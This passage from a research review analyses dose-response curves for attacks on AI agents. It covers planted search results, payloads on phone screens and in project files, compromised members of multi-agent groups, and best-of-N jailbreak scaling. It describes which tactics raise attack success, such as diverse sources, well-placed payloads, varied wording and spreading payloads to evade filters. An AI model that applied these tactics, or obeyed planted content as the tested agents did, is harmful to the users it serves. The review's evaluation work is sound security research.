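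On Gemini 3 Flash, adding copies of a single institutional page left the success rate roughly flat. But when the pages appeared to come from different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three (17, 24 and 34 of 44 tasks). The pattern was similar for a set of sources that cited one another. With three planted pages, their position in the search ranking made no significant difference.

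Chen and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the sources drives the attack. Diversity probably does matter more than the number of copies, but this doesn't show that the agent treats agreement between sources as extra evidence. If each page worked independently with a 39% chance of success, two pages would succeed 63% of the time and three 77%. The measured 55% for two pages is within sampling error of 63%. Some kinds of source may also be more persuasive than others, so a persuasive forum post could account for much of the rise. Testing each page alone would separate these explanations.

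Recording only whether an attack succeeded also misses part of its effect. Across all 13 models in the study, 15% of the failed attacks that used sources citing one another still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

Phone agents, which read a screen and tap on it for the user, seem to respond to copies in the same way. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested M3A, an agent running on GPT-4o, with identical misleading text in one, three or five screen elements that an outsider could control, such as a product description or a social media post. Text meant to make the agent tap something succeeded 38.9% of the time with one element and 33.3% with five. For text meant to make the agent end the task early, the success rate did not change with the number of elements.

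Liu and colleagues suggest that repetition made the agent more sceptical, but a difference of one task can't support that claim. The attack succeeded on seven of 18 tasks (38.9%) with one copy of the payload and on six (33.3%) with five. With so few tasks, the true rate at either dose could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 60%. The test does rule out the copies acting independently, because five independent copies would have succeeded more than 90% of the time.

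A mixture of three elements did much better, succeeding in 15 of 18 tasks (83.3%). One element tried to make the agent tap something, one to make it leave the app and one to make it end the task. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the mixture may have done better simply because it gave the agent three different mistakes to make. In the main experiment, the same agent made these mistakes 37.5%, 8.5% and 56.3% of the time when it faced only one kind of misleading text. If any of the three counted as a success and they occurred independently, the combined rate would be 75%, which is well within the margin of error of the mixture's result. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they scored the mixed runs.

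These results fit the earlier comparison of copied payloads with clumps of norovirus.

### Moving a loop, and keeping it moved

Most attack experiments check whether something went wrong during a run, but they rarely check whether the effect would have lasted. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested this by having GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continue its own writing for 30 steps and inserting text at one of them. Software sorted the results into clusters of similar text, and the measured response was whether a run ended in a different cluster from a twin run with nothing inserted. A different cluster indicates a change of subject or style, not that an attacker achieved a goal, so the results can't be read as hijacking rates.

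The dose ranged from 5 to 400 tokens of text written to fit the conversation and steer it elsewhere. The share of runs that ended in a different cluster reached 50% at about 40 tokens and levelled off near 67%. Estimates of the 50% point from three curve-fitting methods were 36, 41 and 52 tokens.

Kaplanski defines the ED50 as the dose at which the rate of twins ending in different clusters reaches 50%. Here it is 40 tokens, or about two sentences, but much of that 50% occurs without any inserted text. Two untouched twins ended in different clusters 35% of the time because the model chooses its words partly at random, and even 400 tokens added only about 32 percentage points to that floor. In this case, 50% happens to be close to the halfway point between floor and ceiling, which is 51%. But a loop with a floor of 48% would reach 50% after almost no inserted text, even if it were no easier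 to steer.

Kaplanski also tested off-topic text of the same length, a control that many-shot experiments often lack. With this text, 22% to 26% of runs ended in a different cluster, which matched the loop's noise level, so extra length alone was not enough to shift this loop. A loop written as a dialogue was much more sensitive, and five tokens of neutral text changed the outcome in 62% of runs.

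In another version, each new output replaced the previous text entirely. Almost every run then changed cluster, whatever the dose. The change was guaranteed because the inserted text became the loop's entire next state. When Kaplanski showed the model the text without overwriting the state, only 12% to 32% of runs changed cluster. A flat curve near 100% can therefore come from the software around a model and be weak evidence that the model itself is vulnerable.

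Whether a change lasted depended heavily on memory. Kaplanski used two measures of lasting change, both of which required the inserted text to move the run at first. The looser one also required the run to end outside its original cluster, while the stricter one required it to end in the cluster it had moved to.

With a short memory of 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, before the final measurement. At 400 tokens, 36% of runs were still outside their original cluster at the end. Only about 16% met the stricter test, and that share hardly changed across the range of doses. With a full memory, the share of runs outside their original cluster at the end passed 50% at about 400 tokens and levelled off at 75% to 80% by 1,500. Measuring only the dose at insertion would hide the reason for this difference, which is how long the text stayed in the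 context.

The stricter measure then did something odd at high doses. It reached 51% at 1,500 tokens, fell to 32% at 2,000 and partly recovered at 3,000. Kaplanski ran four checks on this dip, two of which appear here:

| Test | 1,500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several different texts joined together, 30 steps | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| One text repeated, 30 steps | 44% | 32% | 40% |
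| Several different texts, 80 steps | 53% | 46% | 46% |

The high doses joined several texts together, but repeating one text produced almost the same dip, so the dip can't be explained by different texts pulling the loop in different directions. The other checks changed how finely the software divided the clusters, measured how unpredictably runs moved between them, and let the loop run for another 50 steps.

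About half of the dip came from timing. The software recorded a run's new cluster at insertion, when most of the text it was sorting was the inserted text. By the end, it was sorting the model's own writing, which could easily fall in a different cluster even if the loop had never gone back. The longer run reduced the dip from 14 percentage points to 4, with an uncertainty range from a 16-point dip to a 7-point rise, so a real fall is still possible. But at all these doses 96% of runs moved at first, and the looser measure did not dip, so the choice of endpoint explains the shape better than recovery at high doses.

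Varied text again displaced runs more often than repeated text. At high doses, 74% to 79% of runs stayed outside their original cluster after several different texts, compared with 54% to 58% after one text repeated to the same length. Kaplanski suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer signal to recover from. A simpler explanation is that 3,000 tokens of repetition contain no more information than a single copy, so the token count overstates the dose. The experiments on search agents, phone agents and loops have little else in common, so their agreement makes this result more believable than any one of them would alone.

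### Where the payload sits, and when the agent reads it

An attacker who plants more payloads also puts them in more places, and payloads work far better in some places than in others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same payload in 36 places, including project files, emails, calendar entries and chat messages. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the payload.

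In one coding test, the payload told an agent running on GPT-5.4 to make a secret list of the project's files. The agent obeyed 86% of the time when the instruction was in the project's README file, 61% in its to-do list, 30% in a data file and 19% in a source code file. Suppose an attacker adds payloads to these places one by one, and each acts independently. The order in which the places fill up changes the curve completely:

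| Payloads in the run | Best places first | Random order | Worst places first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 49% | 19% |
| 2 | 95% | 76% | 43% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% | 78% |
| 4 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The curve looks saturated after one payload if the best places are filled first, but bends upwards if the worst are filled first. A researcher might mistake that upward bend for payloads reinforcing one another, but all three columns use the same four payloads, which don't interact. The earlier rule that independent payloads can't produce a very steep rise holds only if later payloads are no stronger than earlier ones.

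Position within a document matters less. In tests of tool use with GPT-4o, a payload succeeded 51.2% of the time at the end of a document and 39.5% at the start. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, the difference was under one percentage point. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that payloads worked better in the later fields of a tool's response.

Mou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often if the agent could encounter the payload early in the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports a sharper effect in GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs for each position. The success rate fell from 60% when the payload was in the first tool result to 20% in the second, 10% in the third and zero in the fourth and fifth.

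Most of that fall is a matter of exposure. The tasks needed only three tools, and the agent often finished without using all of them:

| Tool result with the payload | Runs in which the agent reached it | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 |

Among runs that reached the payload, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when the payload was in the first position and 57% when it was in the second. Too few runs reached later payloads to show whether those are weaker. According to the paper, cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks. That would be poor protection against an attacker who controls the second result.

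Guo and colleagues separated timing from exposure more carefully. They ran one office task 1,440 times, with GPT-5.4 reading from four applications in every possible order. Among runs in which the agent read the payload, the attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read it first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% of the time when it read it second, third and fourth. These differences are small enough to be chance, so timing seems to matter little once an agent has read a payload. Mou and colleagues did not limit their rates to runs in which the agent read the payload, so exposure may explain their timing effect too.

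A single payload also succeeded less often in longer coding tasks. Its success rate was 23.8% in tasks with one part, 12.2% with two or three parts, and 10.7% with four or five. This drop would be expected if the effect depends on the payload's share of the text, because longer tasks bring in more genuine text. But the length of the file containing the payload had no clear effect, so the cause may be something else about long tasks, such as how much of the user's work remains.

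### Groups with several compromised members

In systems where several agents discuss a problem before answering, the dose can be the number of agents an attacker controls. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such groups with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people's opinions change in discussion. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original opinion, its current one and those of the agents it listens to.

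Suppose that every member hears every other, the honest members all start with the right answer, and the compromised members never give up the wrong one. Let W be the share of attention that goes to compromised members. Let ψ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly other members' opinions pull on an honest agent compared with its own starting opinion. The discussion eventually settles, and the weight an honest agent then gives to the wrong answer is:

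b = ψW / (1 − ψ(1 − W))

Abedini and colleagues derive this for one attacker, but it works for several if they push the same answer and W is their combined share. In a group of ten whose members all receive equal attention, the results are:

| Compromised members | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 0.8 | ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 29% | 100% |
| 2 | 17% | 44% | 100% |
| 3 | 23% | 55% | 100% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | 100% |

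When ψ is 1, honest agents place no lasting weight on their original opinions, so one stubborn member eventually converts everyone and a second has no further effect. For any lower value of ψ, the curve rises smoothly and flattens. It is a Hill curve in W with h = 1, and it reaches 50% when W equals (1 − ψ)/ψ. Adding honest members lowers W, so the effect depends on the share of compromised members rather than on their count alone.

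The same group can appear to have a threshold if it has to vote. When ψ is 0.8, honest members lean towards the right answer if two members are compromised and towards the wrong one if three are. If each honest member votes for the answer it favours, the group's decision flips all at once, although their opinions have changed gradually. In a real group, members would differ, so the step would be less sharp.

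The structure of the group can matter more than the number of attackers. If all the agents communicate only through a central coordinator, an attacker who controls the coordinator moves every other agent's opinion by the full ψ. Compromising more agents has no further effect on the honest ones.

Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches discussions between real language models across several model families and tasks, but the percentages in the table are calculated from the model, not measured. The model also assumes that trust stays fixed, so it can't represent a group becoming suspicious when three members repeat the same unlikely claim. Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that lowers trust in such members during the discussion, which might make the curve flatten sooner or even turn down.

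### Agents from 2026

Several newer agents are almost immune to a standard payload. Guo and colleagues tested eight models with one fixed payload per run, again counting only runs in which the agent read it:

| Model | Coding | Office applications | Other tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
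| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6% |

A recent release date alone doesn't protect a model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is also from 2026. A low attack success rate may reflect the payload as much as the model. Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against GPT-4o, then tried its payloads on GPT-5.4 without further training. Those payloads succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases, while three standard payloads in the same places never succeeded. Mou and colleagues wrapped their injected instructions in six different ways and found a similar spread. GPT-5's rate was 1.2% with a familiar wording and 59.1% with the most effective one.

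A test with one payload per run gives only one point on a dose-response curve. The tests that planted more text in front of 2026 models measured false beliefs and recommendations, and their results vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's brand in 264 attacks, including 88 in which three of the ten results were planted. It often detected that the planted results looked coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attacker's brand only 0.8% of the time.

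When asked which add-on to install for an AI agent, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented one in 17 of 18 cases after three planted results promoted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time. But in a related test with nothing planted, Claude also dismissed the genuine agent software, or the existence of add-ons for it, in eight of ten cases. Some of the resistance behind its flat curve may therefore be general distrust, which also leads it to reject genuine software.

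Zhan and colleagues tested the highest share, five planted passages out of ten, on five 2026 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong verdicts 26.3% of the time, GPT-5.2 39.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 52.4%. The average was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the older models. Some of these errors would probably have happened without the planted passages, but there was no matching baseline to show how many. Each model also had fewer than 100 valid runs. Even so, agents that rarely obey a planted instruction seem fairly easy to mislead about facts when half of what they read is false.

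None of these tests exposed the most resistant agents to dozens of payloads. For GPT-5.6 on coding tasks, a 0.6% chance of success per payload would add up to 11% with 20 independent payloads and 50% with about 115. If the model fails to act because it recognises the wording, 115 copies would be no more likely to succeed than one. The experiments with copies suggest that this is the more likely result for a repeated payload, but they are much weaker evidence that 115 different payloads would add so little.

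## Do more attempts follow the same curve as more content?

An attacker whose payload fails can often try again, for instance by sending another email the next day. Researchers call this a best-of-N attack and count it as successful if at least one of N separate attempts works. They have tested far more attempts than payloads. Some experiments repeat an attack 10,000 times for each request, while most agent experiments use no more than five payloads. If attempts and content followed the same curve, researchers could use the data on attempts to fill the gaps in the data on content.

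### One run or many

The success rate within N attempts can never fall as N grows, because if one of the first ten attempts worked, then one of the first eleven did too. The curve can level off, for example if a service bans the attacker.

The payloads in a run share one context and produce one outcome, so adding an eleventh payload to a run of ten is different from making another attempt. If the eleventh payload triggers a filter, the attack fails even if the first ten would have succeeded without it.

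The two curves coincide when payloads work or fail independently. If each payload works with probability p, ten payloads in one run and one payload in each of ten runs both succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. The curves differ when payloads interact. The table reuses two earlier examples. In the first, payloads add up as evidence, and the success rate follows a Hill curve with h = 4 and an ED50 of ten payloads. In the second, each payload has a 20% chance of working and a 5% chance of triggering a filter that stops the run.

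| Payloads | Independent, p = 5%, either way | Evidence, one run | Evidence, separate runs | Filter, one run | Filter, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 42% | 47% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 53% | 88% |
| 20 | 64% | 94% | 0.2% | 35% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 8% | Over 99.9% |

When payloads work as evidence, the attacker should put them all in one run, because articles in separate runs never corroborate one another. With the filter, the attacker should spread them out, because a detection then stops only one attempt. The distinction between one run and several is less clear when the agent has memory, since text it saved during the first attempt is part of the dose in the second.

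The floor of an attempt curve also differs from that of a content curve, because it rises with the number of attempts. The fact-checking agents described earlier gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time with nothing planted. If every claim carried that same risk, ten runs without any payload would produce at least one wrong verdict 56% of the time. An attempt curve therefore needs a control group with the same number of attempts, rather than a single background rate.

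### Why the average rises slowly

Suppose a third of requests give way on 50% of attempts, a third on 5% and a third on 0.5%. Each group follows its own single-hit curve, but the average looks nothing like one:

| Attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | If every request had the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 48% | 87% |
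| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 80% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.8% | 100% |

From one attempt to 100, the average rises by about 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. As with payloads, the gains come slowly because most of the remaining requests are resistant.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against small open models. One defence, SAGE, has the model assess each request before answering it. With SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, 4.7% of attempts succeeded. If every request had that success rate, 99 of the 100 would have succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, but only 67 did. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 1.8%, so 83 requests would have succeeded at least once under the same assumption, but only 22 did.

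A low success rate per attempt can therefore be a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker achieves. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate safety classifier stopped 95.6%. But after 100 attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier, not a clear difference. The successes against the classifier were concentrated on fewer requests.

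Attempts also have to differ from one another to count as separate chances, so repeating a rejected prompt is like adding copies of a rejected payload. Zhang and colleagues found that in their first version, one attack sent a fixed prompt to a model with its randomness switched off, so its 100 attempts were one attempt repeated. The same problem arises with a classifier that always gives the same text nearly the same verdict. When the researchers sent it one fixed prompt per request, 10 requests passed all 100 times, 86 never passed and four fell in between. Varying the wording while keeping the same format raised the number of broken requests from 13 to 57.

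### From a power law to a drifting exponent

The first influential formula for best-of-N attacks came from Hughes and colleagues in 2024. They made small random changes to the wording of a harmful request and kept sampling until one version worked. As Feng and colleagues recount, the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR within N) ≈ a N^(−b)

This resembles the many-shot power law, but it uses the logarithm of the overall success rate, not an average of logarithms for single answers. When success is close to 100%, the left-hand side almost equals the failure rate, so the formula implies that each doubling of N divides the failure rate by 2^b.

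Hughes and colleagues had found a regularity without a statistical reason for it. Feng and colleagues supplied one in January 2026 with the beta-binomial curve derived earlier, whose failure rate eventually follows a power law. They made about 100 attempts per request, estimated the beta parameter a from the number of successes on each, and extrapolated from the measured failure rate:

failure rate at N = failure rate at 100 × (100/N)^a

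If 30% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and a = 0.4, the formula gives 12% after 1,000. This share falls more slowly when a is smaller, so Feng and colleagues contradict their own formula when they describe a small a as a sign that risk grows quickly.

The test covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. The method's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, when its true rate might be one in 500.

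The rankings of attacks also changed with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random rewording was less successful than a trained attack on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random rewording had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained attack on 75%, according to one of the judges. Testing only one attempt per request would have made the trained attack look more dangerous.

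In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a beta curve did not fit their data. Even after they added a group of immune requests, the curve gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 67.0% they had measured. They attribute the poor fit to some requests succeeding on nearly every attempt while many others succeeded rarely or never.

That split can't explain all of the error. Llama-3.1-8B had 469 successes across 67 requests, so at most four requests could have succeeded on every attempt. Gemma-2-9B had only 22 successes across 15 requests, so no request succeeded on more than eight of 100 attempts, yet the curve predicted 9.3% instead of 15.0%. Zhang and colleagues chose the parameters by matching simple averages of the data, whereas Feng and colleagues used a full likelihood, which may account for part of the difference. Still, a curve that doesn't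 match the data it was fitted to can't support a forecast, and Zhang and colleagues sensibly didn't make one.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes the power law itself. Its model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over barriers. The main statistical assumption is that the logarithm of the success rate per attempt approximately follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely resistant requests are then rarer than a beta distribution implies, so the failure rate falls more and more steeply as N grows.

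Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. The local exponent (the slope of the failure rate on log-log axes) rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A beta-binomial curve also steepens at first, but its slope should then level off at *a*, and Biroli found no plateau. When both were fitted to the first 100 attempts, Biroli's formula predicted later failure rates to within a factor of about 1.2, while the beta-binomial was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other.

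These errors are smaller than they sound. On the smaller model, the two formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by then the failure rate was below 0.1%. The choice of formula matters more with a stricter judge, where up to 43 of the 400 requests (11%) still failed after 10,000 attempts. An error of a quarter in that rate is nearly three percentage points.

The same paper offers an explanation for another disputed result, reported by Halder and colleagues earlier in 2026. They found that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential, in which each further attempt removes a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. Any finite set of requests will produce this. In the three-group example above, almost all the failures after 100 attempts come from the hard group, so each new attempt removes 0.5% of them. In a real dataset, almost all the remaining failures eventually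 come from the single hardest request. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the exponential phase started later in larger subsets. This is good evidence that the phase comes from the dataset rather than the model.

Judges add more uncertainty than formulas do. The two automated judges in Biroli's experiment flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same responses, and a blind human check agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Repeated attempts compound such errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, the measured success rate within 100 attempts would be 63% even for a model that never misbehaved.

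### A straight line that is not a dose-response curve

The public competition on indirect prompt injection described earlier has the largest set of attempts against agents. Dziemian and colleagues plot each model's running total of successes against its number of attempts. The lines are roughly straight, which could look like evidence that risk rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

However, any process with a constant success rate produces a straight line on this kind of plot. If 3% of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts will produce about 30 successes and 2,000 will produce about 60. The chance of at least one success is a different quantity, which reaches 99% after 150 independent attempts. The plot also counts repeated successes on the same scenario, and it can't show the effect of adding more content, since every attempt filled one fixed slot.

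The attempts weren't a random sample either. People learned from the agents' responses and switched freely between models and scenarios. The lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL 235B and SecAlign 70B steepen between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a method that worked and reused it. The lines for two other models bend sharply at the points where participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios. SecAlign 70B's line also has a flat stretch, caused by a fault in access to the model.

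The share of scenarios broken at least once is closer to a best-of-N result. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts and broke 13 of 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly, at about 320 per scenario, and each had a 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, not 35%. Either some scenarios were much harder than others or people concentrated on a few of them. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

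### Results by number of attempts in system cards

Some of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' abilities and safety, give prompt injection results for different numbers of attempts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security firm Gray Swan ran the tests for Opus 4.5, 4.8 and 5.

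| Model and test | Success within N attempts |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" injections | 4.7% at 1, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% at 1, 78.6% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% at 200 |
| Opus 4.8, general injection test | 5.5% at 15 |
| Opus 5, general injection test | 2.0% at 15 |

The Opus 4.6 computer-use curve rises far more slowly than it would if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached the success rate that 200 actually reached. Some cases must have been much more resistant than others, or later attempts must have repeated earlier ones.

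Opus 4.5 has three data points, enough for a rough test. Beta(1, 20) fits the first two, giving 4.8% at 1 attempt and 33% at 10, but it gives 83% at 100 attempts instead of 63%. All three points fit if we assume that 37% of cases are immune and the rest have a 7.5% chance per attempt, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three points are too few to establish a ceiling, but the two curves would be further apart at 1,000 attempts, with Beta(1, 20) at 98% and the curve with immune cases still at 63%.

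A success rate measured at only one number of attempts fits even more curves. If every attempt has the same chance of success in every case, Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts implies about 0.13% per attempt, which would grow to 18% by 150 attempts. If attacks always succeed in 2% of cases and never in the others, the rate would still be 2% at 150 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that, within agent safety, the model improved most at resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder reports that the attacks also failed in all 129 browser scenarios, though a true success rate of up to about 2% could still produce that result. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

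Some published rates come from tests with many attempts but aren't best-of-N results. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported the share of individual attacks that worked, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the share of environments broken at least once could be from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how the successes were spread among them. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives only a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, so the result can't be placed on an attempt curve.

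### Using attempts to predict the effect of content

Attempt curves are most useful as a benchmark for content curves. A researcher can run each task many times with one payload, drawing a different payload each time, and measure how often at least one of five attempts succeeds. If payloads act independently, an attack with five different payloads in one run should succeed at the same rate. A higher rate would suggest that the payloads corroborate one another. A lower rate could mean that they are redundant, that they make the attack easier to detect, or that the same random factors affect all the payloads in a run.

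Payloads in the same run can succeed or fail together even when they don't interact. Suppose an agent opens the user's inbox in half of its runs and obeys any payload it finds there. Five payloads in the inbox succeed 50% of the time, because the agent reads all of them or none. At least one of five separate attempts succeeds 97% of the time, because the agent has five chances to open the inbox. Comparing only runs in which the agent read the payloads would remove this difference.

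Repeated attempts at one dose can't show what happens at a higher dose. If an agent believes a false claim only when two sources agree, 10,000 attempts with one planted source will all fail, but the first attempt with two may succeed. If each attempt in the system-card tests contained one payload, as in the public competition, then a 2% success rate after 15 attempts is weak evidence about a single run with 15 payloads, especially when the attacker wants to plant a false belief.

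## Can an experiment show that a threshold exists?

An agent that believes a false claim only when two sources support it has a threshold of two planted sources. A researcher who planted one source in each of 10,000 runs and never saw the agent repeat the claim might well conclude that one source is harmless. Toxicologists have argued for decades about whether results like this justify that conclusion, partly because "threshold" has two meanings.

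A strict threshold is a nonzero dose below which the content has no effect. A practical threshold is a dose below which any effect is too small to matter for a stated purpose, or too small for a given study to detect. Experiments can establish practical thresholds, but strict ones are much harder to establish, partly for arithmetic reasons.

### What a run of failures rules out

If an attack succeeds with probability r, it fails in all of N independent runs with probability (1 − r)^N. An attack that works 3% of the time would therefore fail in all of 100 runs with a probability of about 5%. So if 100 runs all fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. For N runs that all fail, this limit is approximately 3/N.

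| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a success. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, that many runs will produce no successes only 22% of the time. If one run succeeds, the researcher needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

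The limits in the table also hold only if each run is a fresh draw from the tasks the researcher cares about. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 runs on each of 30 tasks. If 5% of all tasks are easy to attack, a sample of 30 will miss all of them about a fifth of the time. The experiment then provides a lot of information about those 30 tasks, but for tasks in general the limit is 9.5%, as in the first row.

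More runs lower the upper limit on the effect at a low dose but never bring it to zero, and a strict threshold requires an effect of exactly zero below it. *Thresholds in Toxicology and Risk Assessment* (Slob, 1999) makes this point about toxicology. For any curve with a strict threshold, there is another without one that is so close to zero at low doses that no feasible experiment could distinguish them. Slob concluded that toxicologists should estimate how large an effect is at a given dose instead of asking whether it exists.

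Refuting a strict threshold is easier than showing that one exists, because a single successful attack is enough. If an agent sends a file to an attacker's address after reading one payload, and would never do so without the payload, then one payload is not below the threshold.

### Radiation and the straight line

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns radiation and cancer. The linear no-threshold model assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose down to zero, so a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the extra risk. Regulators apply it to random effects, where the dose changes the chance of harm but not its severity. For tissue damage, such as skin burns, they accept thresholds and set limits below them.

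In 2006, the BEIR VII report from the US National Academies judged the evidence on cancer consistent with the linear model. It estimated that a dose of 100 millisieverts (mSv), several times what most people receive from natural sources in a decade, would cause cancer in about one person in 100. About 42 of those 100 people would get cancer from other causes.

Direct observation can't settle the question because the predicted effect is too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 43%, researchers would have to follow about 38,000 exposed people and the same number of unexposed people for life. At 10 mSv, the predicted rise is a tenth as large, and each group would need about 3.8 million people because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Even then, a small difference in smoking between the groups could hide a real effect or create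 a false one.

The same problem affects experiments on agents that make mistakes without being attacked. An action that an agent never takes on its own is easy to study, since 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once if an attack causes it 0.1% of the time. But if an agent already gives wrong verdicts 8% of the time and a small dose raises this to 8.1%, detecting that same 0.1-point increase with 80% probability would take more than a million runs in each group.

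INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, shows how large samples can help detect effects at low doses. In its 2023 results, which covered about 310,000 workers, the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). For the gamma rays that most of these workers received, one gray is about 1,000 mSv. When the researchers included only doses below 100 milligray, the estimated slope roughly doubled but became less certain. This is good evidence against a threshold near 100 milligray, but it provides little evidence about 5 milligray, where the estimated increase would be a fraction of one percent.

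The linear model can underestimate the effect of low doses on agents, although its supporters often call it cautious because they think the true curve probably lies on or below the line at those doses. In the fact-checking experiment of Zhan and colleagues, five planted passages raised the average error rate by 50 percentage points. A straight line from zero through that result predicts a rise of 10 points for one passage, but the measured rise was 32. With many-shot prompts, the line can overestimate the effect instead. A line through the deception result for Claude 2.0 at 205 shots predicts 2.8% at eight shots, but the measured figure was 1.2%. Whether the straight line is a safe default for agents therefore depends on which way the curve bends.

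### When the process is already running

Crump, Hoel, Langley and Peto gave the best theoretical argument for a straight line in 1976, in *Fundamental Carcinogenic Processes and Their Implications for Low Dose Risk Assessment*. People get cancer without being exposed to any particular chemical, so the processes that cause it are already running. If a chemical adds to one of those processes, the first small dose doesn't start from zero. It moves people a little further along a curve they are already on. Write H for that curve, B for the background level and d for the added dose. For small d:

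H(B + d) − H(B) ≈ d × (slope of H at B)

As long as the slope of H at B is above zero, the added risk is proportional to the dose. Because nobody starts near zero, this is true even if H is almost flat there.

The effect is easy to see with the agent that needs two sources. Suppose it repeats a false claim whenever at least two of the pages it reads support that claim. Genuine pages sometimes do so by mistake, at an average of 0.4 pages per run, and planted pages reach the agent only occasionally. If both numbers follow Poisson distributions, the results are:

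| Average planted pages read per run | Error rate with no mistaken genuine pages | Rise in error rate with 0.4 mistaken genuine pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.27 points |
| 0.1 | 0.47% | 2.9 points |
| 1 | 26% | 35 points |

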